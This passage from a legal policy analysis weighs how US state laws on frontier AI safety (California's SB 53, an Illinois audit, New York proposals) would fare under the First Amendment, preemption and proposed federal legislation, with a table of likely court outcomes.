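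The ban on misleading statements restricts speech, but the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. California's courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court applied the term to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements were part of a public controversy. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under older consumer laws, alleging that it marketed its products as safe while speeding up safety testing. If those laws cover such claims, a ban limited to misleading statements about catastrophic risk is hardly a new power.

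The ban on false statements is harder to defend when applied to a chief executive's testimony to a legislature or essay about the future of AI. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A developer could therefore win an as-applied challenge over a political statement, although the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes such a case less likely.

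The table gives the probable results of facial challenges under the First Amendment, assuming that Ninth Circuit case law applies to every duty except the Illinois audit. "High" confidence means a chance of about four in five or better, "moderate" about two in three, and "low" only slightly better than even.

| Duty | Legal character | Closest precedent | Likely result | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
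| Publish a framework | Disclosure of company policy | *X Corp.* | Survives; moderate | Ask which procedures the developer uses, not for its views on risk |
| Follow the framework | Conduct | *Cohen* | Survives; high | Put the duty in a separate section that doesn't depend on publication |
| Publish release facts | Factual disclosure | Training-data ruling | Survives; high | List each fact and require nothing further |
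| Publish risk-assessment summaries | Facts mixed with judgment | *Sanchez* | Survives; low | Require the test, its conditions, the result and any threshold crossed |
| File internal-use summaries | Confidential facts mixed with judgment | *NetChoice* (2024) | Fails; low | Require copies of existing results and say how officials will use them |
| Report incidents | Confidential factual disclosure | *Full Value Advisors* | Survives; high | Name the triggering events and drop the explanation of why they qualify |
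| Undergo an audit | Conduct | Audits of company accounts | Survives; high | Limit the audit to checks against written rules and records |
| Publish the audit summary | Disclosure of another person's findings | *Riley* | Survives; moderate | Have the auditor file it and the state publish it |
| Make no misleading statements | Limit on speech | *Central Hudson*, *Alvarez* | Survives; high | Cover factual claims made to sell products or raise money |

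These estimates could change quickly because the Ninth Circuit has yet to decide xAI's appeal over training data. A ruling that treats product disclosures narrowly would make every publication duty in the table less likely to survive a challenge.

### Requiring safe conduct directly

A legislature could avoid many of the free-speech problems with disclosure rules by regulating conduct directly. It could require developers to protect their models' weights, test each model for biological-weapons risks before release, and withhold any model that fails. Courts generally let governments regulate conduct even when the rule incidentally affects speech.

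A safety duty is easier to defend under the First Amendment when the conduct it regulates involves little expression. A duty to keep model weights on secure computers involves almost none. A ban on release is more open to challenge, because developers may argue that a model's code and answers are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. New York could likewise argue that a ban on releasing a model that designs pathogens targets what the model does.

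Rules about what a model may say are the most vulnerable to a court challenge. In its Colorado case, xAI argued that preventing discriminatory results would require "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". A state that ordered Marlow's model to refuse weapons questions would face a similar argument. It would have a stronger reply than Colorado, because its interest in preventing mass killing doesn't depend on a contested view of fairness, but it would still need to list precisely what help is prohibited.

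Other constitutional objections remain. xAI argued that Colorado was regulating companies with no offices in the state, and a developer could say the same if California banned training a model in Texas. A ban on selling the model in California is easier to defend. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. A standard such as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" could also be challenged as vague. Courts have applied standards of reasonable care for centuries, but they have no settled practice for deciding how much danger from an AI model is reasonable. And if officials had to approve each release in advance, a developer could attack the scheme as a prior restraint on speech, which courts treat with particular suspicion.

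California had political and practical reasons for choosing disclosure. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* says that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly out of concern that strict rules would burden them against global competitors, then commissioned a group of experts whose report shaped SB 53. Legislators could also fairly say that nobody knew which score on which test made a model safe, and a badly set threshold could block useful models or give a dangerous one the state's approval.

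That explains why there is no safety threshold better than it explains why there are no other conduct duties. A state can require developers to test for weapons risks or keep their weights secure without knowing what a safe model looks like. It could require them to run specified tests and report the measured results. Marlow would then not have to write about its view of the future, and the state would know that someone had looked for the danger. Legislators would have to give an agency a clear mandate to update the tests, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

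Proposals for direct control have become more forceful since the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In November, Boston 25 News reports, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models, alleging that they violated California's Unfair Competition Law. The groups must persuade a judge to order a halt that no legislature has enacted. The court's task would be easier if a statute defined unsafe conduct and specified the remedy.

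### If one duty falls, or Congress acts

A court that struck down the risk-assessment summaries could easily leave the rest of SB 53 in place. Marlow would still publish the factual part of its transparency report. Striking down the duty to publish a framework would be more disruptive, because California put the duties to write, implement, comply with and publish it in one sentence. A court could remove the word "publish" and leave a grammatical sentence that requires developers to write and follow unpublished safety rules. The state would then have to show that legislators would have wanted those rules without publication. A challenger would dispute this by citing the word "transparency" in the Act's title. In Illinois, the audit would have little purpose if a court struck down the duties that the auditor checks.

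Federal preemption could displace even otherwise valid duties, but an executive order can't preempt state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. The Justice Department could argue that existing federal rules conflict with SB 53, but few such rules address catastrophic AI risk.

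Congress could settle the matter by statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording could cover most of a frontier AI framework but might still let states act against misleading statements to customers. Any bill the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027 and need to be reintroduced.
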